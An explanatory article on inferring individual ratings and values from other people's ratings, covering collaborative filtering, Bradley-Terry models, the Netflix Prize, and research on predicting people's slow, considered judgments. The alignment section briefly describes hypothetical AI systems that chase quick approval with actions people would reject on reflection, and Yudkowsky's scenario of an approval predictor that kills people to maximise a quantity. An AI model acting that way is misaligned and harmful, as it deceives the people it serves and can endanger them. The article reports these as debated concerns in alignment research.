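# Inferring individual values and preferences from other people's ratings

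## The problem of filling in one person's missing ratings

Collaborative filtering methods predict how a person would rate something from many other people's ratings. Shops and film services use them to decide what to recommend. Researchers have also applied this kind of inference to moral dilemmas, political statements and chatbot answers, where the predicted judgment comes closer to what people ordinarily call their values.

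The data form a table with a row for each person, a column for each item (a film, a statement, a dilemma, a model's answer), and a rating in each filled cell. Most cells stay empty because nobody has time to judge everything. The people who filled in cells are the raters, and the person whose missing ratings are to be predicted is the target person. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described the task as "matrix filling". Its system predicted how much readers of Usenet, an early network of discussion boards, would like articles they had not yet opened. In an older system, Tapestry, readers chose whose evaluations to follow. GroupLens used the ratings to work this out, on the heuristic that people who have agreed before will probably agree again.

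### A worked example

Three people have rated some of five items on a scale from 1 to 5, and Ana has not rated E.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Cai | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The other two ratings of E average 3, which doesn't help predict whether Ana would like it. A nearest-neighbour method does better by giving more weight to raters whose past ratings resemble hers. It first subtracts each person's mean over the items they share with Ana, A to D, which is 3 for all three people. This leaves Ana with +2, −2, +2, −2 and Ben with +2, −1, +1, −2. Multiplying the two rows cell by cell and adding the products gives 12. Dividing by the square root of the product of their sums of squares, √(16 × 10) or about 12.65, gives a correlation of +0.95. The same steps for Cai give −0.95.

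The prediction is Ana's own mean plus a weighted average of how far each rater's score for E lies from that rater's mean, with the correlations as weights:

3 + [0.95 × (5 − 3) + (−0.95) × (1 − 3)] / (0.95 + 0.95) = 5

Ben's high rating raises the prediction. Cai's low rating raises it by just as much, because Cai's past ratings have been the opposite of Ana's, and consistent disagreement is as informative as consistent agreement.

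The exact figure depends on small choices, such as which ratings go into each person's mean. The formula in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering* (Breese, Heckerman and Kadie, 2013), a Microsoft Research study from 1998, uses each person's mean over everything they have rated. Ben's mean then rises to 3.4, Cai's falls to 2.6, and the prediction for Ana is 4.6.

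Four shared items are also very little evidence. With only two, the correlation is always exactly +1 or −1 (unless somebody gave both items the same score), however little the two people have in common. Breese and colleagues measured how having fewer ratings affects accuracy by hiding ratings that people had given and comparing them with the predictions. On film ratings from 0 to 5, a correlation method's predictions were off by 1.26 points on average when it had two ratings from the target person, and by 0.99 when it had all but one.

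Hiding known ratings is a convenient test, but the filled cells are not a random sample of the table. People mostly rate what they have chosen to read or watch, and they tend to choose what they expect to like. A method can therefore do well on the hidden cells but worse on cells that were always empty. To address this problem, Resnick and colleagues planned a trial in which every participant would rate every article in a training set. They also reported an earlier study that gave reason to doubt the whole approach, because it found very small correlations between five people's preferences among newswire articles. As they pointed out, a larger sample might have contained better-matched pairs, but there is no guarantee that people's preferences will agree enough.

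### Comparisons in place of scores

Raters often see two items and pick the better one, which spares them from deciding what a 4 means. The usual tool for turning such comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each item y a hidden score s(y), and takes the probability that a rater prefers y to z to be

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(y) − s(z))))

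This is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Fitting the model to data means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. Suppose raters preferred y to z in three comparisons out of four, and z to w in three out of four. The best-fitting gap between the scores in each pair is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. So y scores about 2.2 higher than w, and the model gives y a 90% chance of being preferred to w, even though no rater compared them.

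Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey of the statistics involved, that adding 10 to every score changes no probability. Only the differences between scores within a set are meaningful. If Ana's and Ben's scores are fitted separately, a 7 for Ana and a 5 for Ben do not show that she likes the item more than he does.

In its basic form, the model gives each item one score, which is the same for everyone. One could fit it to Ana's comparisons alone, but it takes at least 49 comparisons to link fifty items, and many more to estimate their scores precisely. Estimating Ana's scores from only a few of her judgments therefore requires using other people's judgments too.

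### Four assumptions about shared structure

Using other people's ratings to predict one person's missing ratings is justified only if people's judgments share some structure. If Ana's ratings were unrelated to anyone else's, ratings from a million other people would not help. Methods differ in how much shared structure they assume. Four assumptions cover most methods, and they are listed here from strongest to weakest.

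**All people are alike.** Under this assumption, any difference between two raters is noise, caused by something like tiredness or pressing the wrong key. The best guess for anyone, even someone who has rated nothing, is then the average of everybody's ratings, so Ana's predicted rating for item E is 3. The assumption is false if people disagree consistently, as Ana and Cai do four times in a row. Breese and colleagues tested it on real data by including a baseline that recommended the most popular items to everyone. They used two weeks of television viewing from 1996, with all but one of each person's programmes known. On a 100-point measure of how high a list placed the hidden programme, the baseline scored 13.9 and the best personalised method scored 44.9.

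**There are a few types of people.** Under this assumption, each person belongs to one type, and once we know the type, their rating of one item doesn't help predict their rating of another. We therefore use Ana's known ratings to infer her type, and her type to predict her missing rating. Suppose there are two equally common types, and each of Ana's four ratings is three times as likely to come from a member of the first type as from a member of the second. The odds that she belongs to the first are then 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1, so her predicted rating for E is very close to that type's average for E. Breese and colleagues estimated the number of types from the data and found three among television viewers, seven among visitors to Microsoft's website and nine among film raters.

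The assumption fails if people mix the tastes of several types, or if members of one type still differ from each other in patterned ways. The television data suggest that it does fail, since the three types scored 16.5, barely above the popularity baseline. Even if the assumption is not quite true, it can still be useful when few of a person's ratings are known. On film ratings, the types gave a smaller average error than the correlation method when two ratings per person were known (1.13 against 1.26), but a larger one when all but one were known (1.10 against 0.99).

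**People differ along a few dimensions.** Films might vary in violence and pace, and a viewer might care about either, both or neither. Each person and each item has a position on every dimension, and the rating depends on how well the two match. Matrix factorisation learns these positions from the ratings alone. Types are the special case in which everybody sits at one of a few points. Without that restriction, a few ratings can be enough to place Ana anywhere, including at a combination of tastes that no rater shares, and to predict her rating for every item with a known position. In the table above, one dimension accounts for nearly all the differences in ratings, with Ana and Ben towards one end and Cai at the other.

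The assumption that people who agreed in the past will agree again fails when a judgment depends on something peculiar to one person and one item, such as the memory of watching a film with a friend who has since died. It also fails when agreement in one field does not carry over to another. Resnick and colleagues suspected that two readers might agree about technical articles but not about jokes, so they kept a separate table for each newsgroup.

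**Individuals scatter around a group average.** This assumption requires no types and no small set of dimensions. It supposes only that the target person comes from the same population as the raters, and that the raters show how widely that population spreads. The matching method is partial pooling, which estimates each person separately but pulls each estimate towards the group's. Take the question of how highly Ana rates comedies in general. In the simplest version,

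estimate = w × (Ana's own average) + (1 − w) × (the group's average), with w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of comedies Ana has rated. The constant k is the variance of one person's ratings around their own average, divided by the variance of people's averages around the group's average. If k is 4, the group's average is 3, and Ana's ratings average 5, then her estimate is 3 before she has rated any comedies, 4 after four ratings, and 4.8 after thirty-six. When people hardly differ from each other, k is very large and everyone's estimate is close to the group's average, as under the first assumption. As the differences between people grow, k shrinks towards zero and Ana's estimate moves close to her own average.

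Partial pooling works badly when the target person is unlike the group. If the raters include nobody from her community, it pulls her estimate towards people she does not resemble, most strongly when she has given the fewest ratings. A group can also consist of two opposed camps, in which case its average may match nobody's opinion. Partial pooling also informs only estimates of the quantity pooled. If item E is a war film, we cannot predict Ana's rating of it from her liking for comedies without a further assumption that connects the two.

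### Ratings, preferences and values

All of these methods fill an empty cell with a predicted rating, which is easy to over-interpret. A rating is one person's answer to one question at one moment. The designers of GroupLens considered having readers rate the quality of the writing, the authority of the author, or how well they thought other readers would like the article. Any of these questions would have produced different ratings. People can also rank articles in the same order but use the scale differently. If one reader gives only scores from 3 to 5, another gives only scores from 1 to 3, and their ratings rise and fall together, GroupLens treats a 5 from the first as grounds for predicting a 3 from the second.

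That order is a preference, meaning how a person ranks items when asked or when choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such an ordering may describe what a person is disposed to choose, what they like more, or what they judge better all things considered. A smoker who reaches for a cigarette while thinking it would be better not to prefers smoking in the first sense and not smoking in the third.

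A value is what a person holds to be good or important, such as honesty or beauty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so a record of preferences leaves out what would explain how someone will judge a new case. For example, in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 written answers about how an AI model should behave, taken from PRISM, a survey of people in 75 countries. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter, though these percentages are approximate because two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately. Some respondents who mentioned truthfulness wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinion, and others wanted unpopular views to get a hearing. Two of these people could easily prefer the same answer today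 and disagree about the next one. If they had only compared pairs of answers, the data would not have included their reasons or how strongly they felt.

Researchers often use preferences as a stand-in for values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and judged that 82% did this and that 79% neither defined nor described values. The 82% figure is probably inflated because they built the sample outwards from four papers closely tied to learning from human feedback, but it is still a large share of an influential literature.

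### The same problem in training language models

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend or value. Its most common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also has to deal with missing ratings. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, so that it can score any answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The comparisons come from few people. Only 29 of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues read stated how many raters took part, and the number was mostly below 100, with one exception at 13,000. Ouyang and colleagues, who used RLHF in 2022 to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, acknowledged that it aligned the model with the preferences of a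 specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than with broader human values. But the finished system answers anyone who writes to it. Nearly all of these users have an empty row in the table of ratings, and a standard reward model fills those rows as though everyone had the same preferences.

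## Film and joke ratings: predicting one person's taste from a crowd's

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs, offered a million dollars to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. The contest, the Netflix Prize, ran until 2009 and made matrix factorisation the standard method of collaborative filtering. Netflix published about 100 million ratings, from 1 to 5 stars, that 480,000 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films. A table with a row for each customer and a column for each film would have 8.5 billion cells, and the ratings would fill about 1.2% of them. Koren, Bell and Volinsky, whose team took the lead in 2007, wrote in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009) that earlier public data sets were orders of magnitude smaller.

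Netflix withheld about 3 million further ratings and asked teams to predict them. It scored the predictions by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large misses more weight. Two predictions that are each off by one star have an RMSE of 1, while one perfect prediction and one that is off by two stars have an RMSE of 1.41, though the average miss is one star in both cases.

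Predicting each film's average rating for everybody gives an RMSE of about 1.05 on the Netflix data. Netflix's own software scored 0.9514, so the target, a 10% improvement, was 0.8563. Koren and colleagues' team had improved on Netflix by 8.43% in 2007 and, after joining with another team, by 9.46% in 2008. An enlarged version of the team won in 2009 with 0.8567. Netflix judged the final on a separate half of the hidden ratings, where its own software scored 0.9525, so the winning improvement was 10.06%.

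Going from 1.05 to 0.857 removes about a third of the squared error. Thousands of teams worked for three years without removing the other two thirds.

### The model

Matrix factorisation predicts a rating as the sum of four terms:

predicted rating = μ + b(item) + b(person) + q(item) · p(person)

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The item's offset, b(item), is how far its ratings lie above or below that average, and the person's offset, b(person), is how much more generous or severe their ratings are than average. In Koren and colleagues' example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and a critical viewer named Joe gives 0.3 less than average. The first three terms predict 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

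The fourth term adjusts the prediction for Joe's particular taste. Each film has a list of numbers (a vector) for how much of each dimension it has, and each person has a list of the same length for how much they like each dimension. Multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the products gives the adjustment. Suppose there are two dimensions, *Titanic*'s list is (0.9, −0.2) and Joe's list is (−0.5, 0.5). The adjustment is −0.45 − 0.10 = −0.55, and the prediction drops to 3.35.

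The offsets account for much of the variation in ratings, but not for differences in how people rank films. Joe's severity lowers all his predicted ratings equally, and each film's offset changes its predicted rating by the same amount for everyone. Only the fourth term, the product of the two vectors, represents individual preferences. Without it, the model would rank the films identically for all 480,000 customers.

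The model has no information on genre, actors or plot, but people who know the films can often name the dimensions. When Koren and colleagues plotted films by the two most important ones, the first ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious films with strong female leads, and the second from mainstream formula films to quirky independent ones. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* were side by side, though a third dimension separated them. The only apparent link between the two is that both are classics by famous directors. Other dimensions may have no meaning anyone can put into words, so a good prediction may not come with a reason the person would recognise.

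### How the numbers are found

Fitting means choosing the offsets and vectors that best reproduce the known ratings. The usual procedure is stochastic gradient descent, which a contestant writing as Simon Funk popularised in a December 2006 blog post.

1. Set all offsets to zero and give every person and film a vector of small random numbers.
2. Take one known rating, compute the model's prediction, and subtract it from the rating. The difference is the error e.
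3. Adjust the film's vector q and the person's vector p slightly, so that the same prediction would now be closer: q becomes q + γ(e·p − λq), and p becomes p + γ(e·q − λp), using the old values on the right-hand side. The offsets change in the same way.
4. Move on to the next rating. After the last one, start again from the first, and stop when predictions for a set of ratings held out of the fitting no longer improve.

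The constant γ sets the size of each step, and λ sets a penalty explained below. Suppose Joe actually gave *Titanic* 3 stars, so e is 3 − 3.35 = −0.35. With γ at 0.1 and λ at 0.02, Joe's vector moves from (−0.5, 0.5) to about (−0.53, 0.51) and the film's from (0.9, −0.2) to about (0.92, −0.22). If the offsets stay fixed, the prediction falls from 3.35 to 3.30. The step also changes everyone else's predicted rating for *Titanic* and Joe's predicted rating for every other film, which is how one person's rating informs a prediction about another person.

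Another method is alternating least squares. Finding both sets of vectors at once is hard because each is multiplied by the other, but if the film vectors are held fixed, finding the best person vectors is an ordinary regression with an exact solution. The method solves for the person vectors, then holds them fixed and solves for the film vectors, and repeats until the vectors barely change. Each person's regression is independent of the others, so many computers can share the work.

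The penalty λ reduces overfitting. If a customer has only three ratings, countless vectors of fifty numbers would fit them perfectly, but most would predict that customer's other ratings badly. The penalty rises with the size of the numbers, so a vector moves away from zero only as far as the ratings justify. This is close to partial pooling. In the version that applies the penalty once per person, with everything else fixed, the best offset for someone with n ratings is n / (n + λ) times the average amount by which their ratings exceed the rest of the prediction. The factor n / (n + λ) is the weight from the formula for Ana's liking for comedies, with λ in place of k.

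Winning the prize took more than factorisation. Koren and colleagues' winning entries for the yearly progress prizes blended more than a hundred sets of predictions, though most came from variants of the model above. The single models they compared scored between about 0.875 and 0.91, and the best one let offsets and tastes change over time.

### Why so few ratings can be enough

Filling the Netflix table's 8.5 billion cells from 100 million ratings is plausible because far fewer than 8.5 billion numbers have to be estimated. A model with k dimensions describes each person and each item with k numbers. For m people and n items, that makes k(m + n) numbers, but k² of them are redundant, which leaves k(m + n − k). For example, doubling everybody's first number and halving every film's first number changes no prediction. At 50 dimensions, the Netflix table requires about 25 million numbers,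 not counting the offsets, which is 0.3% of the number of cells and a quarter of the number of ratings.

Suppose, for example, that there are no offsets and only one dimension, so every person's row of ratings is a multiple of the same pattern. If Ben rates two films 4 and 2, and Ana rates the first one 2, then her rating for the second must be 1. With fifty dimensions, at least fifty ratings from Ana are needed to determine her row, or fewer if a penalty is used to choose among the rows that fit her ratings. The average Netflix customer had rated about 209 films.

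In 2009 Emmanuel Candès and Benjamin Recht proved that, under certain conditions, a table can be recovered exactly from some of its cells. Their method finds the table that matches every observed cell and has the smallest sum of singular values, which measure how much each dimension contributes. For a square table with n rows and a small number of dimensions r, the number of observed cells the method needs grows roughly as n^1.2 × r × log n. The whole table has n² cells, so the share people must fill in shrinks as the table grows.

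The theorem assumes that the table has few dimensions (in mathematical terms, a low rank), that the observed cells are a random sample of the table, and that no pattern in it is confined to a single person or item. For example, a table that is zero everywhere except for a single 5 has only one dimension, but it looks the same as a table of zeros unless somebody observes that one cell. A liking specific to one person and one film is a milder case of the same problem.

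People's tastes have quirks and their ratings contain noise, so real ratings meet the first two conditions only approximately, and nobody expects exact recovery. The assumption of random sampling is even less accurate.

### People rate what they chose to see

The Netflix data suggest that people's choice of which films to rate reflects their taste. A team's model made more accurate predictions when it used the list of films each person had rated as well as the stars they gave. If people had picked films at random, the list would have contained no information about their taste.

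Benjamin Marlin, Richard Zemel and colleagues measured the effect in 2007 with users of Yahoo's online radio service. They asked people to rate randomly drawn songs and compared the results with ratings of songs that users had picked themselves. The random songs got much lower ratings, and many users said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Netflix's test could not detect this effect because its hidden ratings were also of films that people had chosen.

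The more selective people are about what they watch and rate, the more the average rating can mislead. Suppose that half of a hundred people would give a film 5 stars and half would give it 1, for a true average of 3. If 90% of those who would like it watch and rate it, but only 10% of the others do, the film will get forty-five 5s and five 1s, an average of 4.6. The predicted rating for a new person then starts from 4.6 instead of 3.

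If the probabilities are known, one can correct the average by weighting each rating by one over the probability that it would be observed. The forty-five 5s then count as 45 / 0.9 = 50 ratings, the five 1s as 5 / 0.1 = 50, and the average is 3 again. In practice the probabilities have to be estimated, which is easiest with a small sample of ratings for randomly assigned items. When some probabilities are tiny, a few ratings get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. Weighting also can't correct for people who would never watch the film, because the data contain no ratings from them.

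Marlin and colleagues instead modelled the choice to rate alongside the rating. If people are more likely to rate songs they love than songs they dislike, a missing rating is weak evidence of dislike, which the model can use. Modelling both improved their predictions for the random songs.

Whether a correction is worth making depends on the purpose. A film service mostly wants to know how much customers will enjoy films they would be willing to watch. The films people have chosen to watch are a reasonable sample for that, but a poor one for predicting how someone would judge things they would never have sought out.

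### Ratings vary when the same person repeats them

Some of the error left in the Netflix teams' predictions was probably impossible to remove, because people rate the same film differently at different times. In 2009 Xavier Amatriain, Josep Pujol and Nuria Oliver had people rate the same films more than once. The RMSE between a person's ratings of the same films ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 across their comparisons.

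This gives a rough floor for the error of any method. If each rating is a stable opinion plus noise, and the noise on two occasions is independent, the difference between two ratings contains the noise from both. The noise in a single rating is therefore smaller than that difference by a factor of √2, or between about 0.4 and 0.6 stars. Even a perfect estimate of the stable opinion would miss by that much. Noise of this size would account for between a fifth and a little under half of the winning Netflix entry's squared error. The comparison is loose, because the raters were different people and the study was small, but it suggests that the winning entry's error was still well above the floor. A person's earlier rating of a film also predicted their later one better than the winning entry predicted ratings withheld from it.

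Some inconsistency in a person's ratings is systematic rather than random. Koren and colleagues describe people whose standards drift, so that an average film that once got 4 stars now gets 3, and people who judge each film against the ones they rated just before it. Tastes change too, as when a fan of psychological thrillers moves on to crime dramas. Their model lets the person's offset and vector vary with the date, which improved predictions enough that they call these effects particularly important. They also mention that a different member of the household may start using the account. The account's row in the table then combines ratings from more than one person, and predictions from it reflect a mixture of their tastes.

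### New people, and when to trust the average

These methods need some ratings from the target person. A new customer has no offset or vector, so the prediction is just the overall mean plus the film's offset, which is the same for every new customer. Recommender researchers call this the cold start problem. Once the person has rated a few films, the system can keep all the film vectors fixed and solve only for that person's vector, which is quick.

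Other information can help until a person has rated enough films. Koren and colleagues add together vectors for each of the person's known attributes, such as age group or income level, and for each item they have bought or browsed. They use the sum as a provisional description of the person's taste. A new film has no ratings yet, so a description of its content may be the only information available. The radio service Pandora paid trained music analysts to score each song on hundreds of characteristics, so it could recommend a song that nobody had rated.

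How many ratings does it take before similarity to other people becomes worth using? Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, answered this with ratings of jokes. They used Jester, a website where people rated a hundred jokes from −10 to +10. Unusually, 14,116 of its 73,421 participants had rated every joke, so the comparison didn't suffer from people choosing what to rate. (Those who sat through a hundred jokes may not have typical senses of humour, though.)

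They randomly split 14,000 of these people into communities of 250, about the number of stable relationships a person can maintain. For each community they set aside 25 random jokes for testing and assumed that people had already rated between 5 and 75 of the others. Each strategy was used to predict which joke a given person would find funnier in each of the 300 pairs of test jokes. They repeated the procedure 2,000 times. Because the decisions were simulated from real ratings, the results show how well each strategy would work but not whether people use it.

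Copying one random person's ratings was right for 54% of pairs, barely better than a coin toss. People's senses of humour had little in common, with an average correlation of 0.11 between two participants. But when people had rated only a few jokes, the best strategy was to follow the average of the whole community, or of everybody whose ratings seemed at least somewhat similar. At the fewest jokes rated, one of these two strategies did best for more than four fifths of people, but at 75 jokes this fell to 10%. Weighting everyone by similarity, or following the ten most similar people, overtook the plain average after about 15 jokes.

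The reason is that similarity is hard to measure. If two people's tastes are unrelated, the correlation between their ratings of five jokes will typically be about 0.5 away from zero by chance. With 75 jokes, the figure is about 0.12. Real differences in similarity were small by comparison. A typical participant's correlations with everybody else had a standard deviation of 0.13. If someone's taste appears to match Ana's after five jokes, the match is therefore almost certainly a coincidence. Copying the single most similar person was almost never the best strategy for anybody, at any level of experience. The ideal size for the group of similar people was about a hundred when little was known and about thirty when a lot was known.

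Accuracy varied widely around these averages. After 25 jokes, following the whole community was right for over 70% of pairs for people with mainstream taste, but for less than half for people whose taste ran against the community's. People with unusual taste gained most from finding the few who shared it, and following the ten most similar people helped them even after they had rated only a few jokes. But a new person's first few ratings are weak evidence of whether their taste is mainstream or unusual, so a system that starts everyone near the average, as partial pooling does, will work worst for people with unusual taste.

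The switching points would be different in other settings. Analytis and colleagues expect that people need more experience in real life, because friends tend to resemble each other and small differences take longer to detect. But the pattern was the same when they used communities of 25 or put all 14,000 people into one.

### One stranger's report against one's own forecast

In the joke study, a random stranger's ratings were almost useless. Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Timothy Wilson seem to have found the opposite in two experiments published in *Science* in 2009. Undergraduates predicted their own enjoyment of an event better from one other student's report than from information about the event itself.

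In the first experiment, described in National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 women each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Each woman first predicted how much she would enjoy the date, based on either the man's profile and photograph or how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. She then received the other information, so that all the women knew the same things when the date began. The gap between predicted and actual enjoyment was half as large when women predicted from another woman's report. The study's abstract counts only 25 women, presumably because it leaves out the eight who were the first to meet each man and so had no earlier report to read.

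In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that they were told would be used to sort them into one of three personality types. Half read descriptions of the types before predicting how each label would make them feel. The other half learned only how one student had felt after receiving the least flattering label. All of them then received that label, and the predictions of those who had relied on the other student's reaction were 63% closer to how they actually felt.

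Even after going on the date, three quarters of the women thought that the profile and photograph would have predicted it better than this method.

The conflict with the joke study mostly disappears because the two studies involved different kinds of prediction. Choosing the funnier of two jokes for Ana requires knowing how her taste differs from other people's. Predicting how pleasant a five-minute date will be requires knowing roughly how pleasant such dates are, and the women who read the profiles underestimated this. Anyone who had been on a date could correct that error. In the model, one stranger's report is a noisy estimate of the overall mean plus the item's offset. It can be very useful when the alternative is a poor guess, but it provides no information about the person's own vector.

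In extracts reprinted in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), on Deric Bownds' MindBlog, Gilbert and colleagues write that another person's report predicts better than one's own imagination when individual differences are small and errors of imagination are large, and worse when the reverse is true. They add that nobody knows which is more common in everyday life. Their own cases favour the report, because the students came from one social network and nearly everybody dislikes being told they have an unattractive personality.

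The experiments also compared the two kinds of information with each other, so they don't show how well people would predict with both. Walsh and Ayton (2009) say the benefit arises when people are denied the information they need to use their imagination. In *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues studied people who consult a crowd to better judge their own tastes. In their model, the gain depends on how sharply the person discriminates between items, how diverse the crowd is, and how similar its preferences are to the person's. But similarity may be less valuable than people think. In *Predicting what we will like*, a follow-up to the 2009 experiments, Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015) report that asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend.

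### Recommenders since the prize

Most large services now learn from behaviour, because people click far more often than they rate. Koren and colleagues had already described how to adapt the model to this kind of data. The table records whether a person watched or bought an item, which the model treats as a sign that they probably like it. Each cell also gets a confidence weight that grows with, for example, how often they came back to the item, and fitting multiplies the cell's squared error by that weight. A single purchase counts for less than repeated purchases or viewings because it might have been a present for someone else.

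Many recommenders in 2025 and 2026 still rely on the product of two vectors, usually in the stage that narrows millions of items down to a few hundred. Neural networks now compute these vectors, one from the person's recent activity and the other from the item's content and other features, so a new item can have a vector before anyone has seen it. The code that X, formerly Twitter, published in January 2026 uses this method to select posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. A larger model then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost each one, and the system orders the feed by a weighted sum of these probabilities.

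For plain rating tables, the older model has held up better than the research literature once suggested. When Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues re-examined 26 published neural recommenders, they could reproduce only 12, and carefully tuned older and simpler methods beat 11 of those. The newer systems' main advantage is that they can use extra information, such as the text of a post or the order in which someone watched a series of videos. They also predict something different from ratings. A system trained only on viewing would count a film as a success even if the Netflix customer who watched it thought it was bad and gave it 2 stars.

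## Fermi questions and fact-checks: predicting considered judgments from quick ones

Clicks and star ratings mostly record quick judgments, which people may revise when they look into something properly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, give the example of a student choosing video lectures. A lecture can seem useful at first glance and turn out to be full of errors once someone checks its sources. The student would rather watch lectures that hold up when checked, but a service that learns from clicks and likes has hardly any data on which ones do.

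Evans and Stuhlmüller's team, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the research organisation Ought, wanted to predict what a person would conclude after long thought, which they called a slow judgment. If checking one lecture takes five hours, collecting millions of checks is impractical. The team therefore proposed collecting a few slow judgments and many quick ones, then using a model to predict a person's slow judgment from their own quick judgments and from other people's judgments of the same question. This was an early use of collaborative filtering for AI alignment.

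### Acting on what a person would conclude

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014 that an AI system could estimate how highly a person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then take the action with the highest estimate. He called such systems approval-directed, in contrast to systems that pursue a goal and may do harm if somebody has specified the goal slightly wrong. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides about the project, Evans gives five days as an example of how long the person might think.

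Nobody can spend five days thinking about everything a machine does, so the machine has to predict most of the ratings. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano describes a system that gets the person's help with 1% of questions and predicts what they would have said about the other 99%. He defines a considered judgment as the answer someone would write down after a few days' work, using any tools they like, including an oracle that gives their own considered judgment on any other question. The definition is circular, but a fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one consistent set of answers exists. The answers need not be good, and Christiano concedes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than their first reaction.

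Evans argues that a system trained to optimise for quick judgments, which are easy to collect, may do well at first because quick and slow judgments are correlated. But as it gets better at winning quick approval, it will find actions that look good at a glance and that the person would reject on reflection.

Christiano later used the broader term "act-based" for systems that serve their users' short-term preferences. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, he argues that such systems can tolerate errors, because even a very crude model of people would predict that they would not approve of being killed. However, such a system has only as much foresight as its user. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, disputed the claim about errors. According to a comment by Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky objected that a model trained to predict approval might learn that people approve of whatever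 maximises some quantity, and then kill them to maximise it.

They disagree about how predictions behave in situations unlike the training data, which a low average error does not show. Christiano himself gives the extreme example of random questions. Nearly all of them are meaningless, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and still be wrong about every question anyone would want to ask. He proposes training the predictor on the same sort of questions it will have to answer in use. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* adds that a system should detect when its predictions are unreliable, so that it can ask a person or take an action known to be safe.

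### Two tasks with time limits

Evans and colleagues tested the prediction step on two kinds of question. One kind, Fermi questions, requires rough estimates. Without looking anything up, participants judged how likely it was that a statement was true, such as that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Another statement was that the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15 million. Moscow has over 12 million people, so this could only be true if the angle were barely more than one degree. Someone who works this out can be certain that the statement is false, but few people will manage it in 15 seconds.

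The other task used statements by American politicians and journalists that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already assessed. Here participants could search the web.

Participants answered each question three times, each time giving the probability that a statement was true. On the Fermi questions they had 15 seconds for a first answer, 60 more seconds to revise it, and then another 180. For the political statements the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The team recruited volunteers through social media because, in a pilot with paid workers, it had struggled to reward honest effort without also encouraging people to look up the Fermi answers.

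The team collected 18,577 judgments from 619 people on 2,379 Fermi questions, and 7,974 judgments from 594 people on 1,769 political statements. In both tasks the median participant answered only five questions. Since each answer has three versions, the Fermi table contains about 6,200 person-question pairs. That is fewer than three people per question on average, compared with more than 5,000 ratings for the average Netflix film.

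### Treating each person as three users

Here the table of people and items has a third dimension, time. Evans's slides illustrate this with Mitt Romney's claim that he had cut the size of Massachusetts's government. A hypothetical Alice thinks the claim 50% likely after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute and 20% after about five minutes. Bob starts at 55% and rises to 70%. The model has to predict Alice's final judgment, even if that judgment is mistaken.

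To use standard methods, Evans and colleagues treated each combination of a person and a time limit as a separate user. Alice's quick, medium and slow answers each got their own row, and the task was to fill the empty cells in the slow rows. If Bob's quick answers tend to resemble Alice's slow ones, a nearest-neighbour method can use his to predict hers. But the table no longer shows that Alice's three rows belong to the same person or what order they come in. To keep the order, the team also built a neural version of collaborative filtering, which learns a vector for each person and each question and produces the whole sequence of judgments from these vectors.

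Another method, a Bayesian regression, pooled everyone's judgments on each question and modelled how they changed with time. It did not distinguish between people, so it predicted the same slow judgment for everyone on a given question.

People's medium judgments are often the same as their slow ones, which could have made the test trivial. So for every slow judgment in the test set, the team deleted that person's medium judgment of the same question from the training data, and in 80% of cases their quick judgment too. Most predictions then had to come from other people's answers to the question and the person's own answers to different questions.

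### The best method ignored who was answering

The table gives the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual slow judgments. For the columns with few slow judgments, the team removed the slow judgment from 97% of the training pairs to simulate a budget spent mostly on quick answers.

| Method | Fermi, all training data | Fermi, few slow judgments | Political, all training data | Political, few slow judgments |
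|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression ignoring who answers | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
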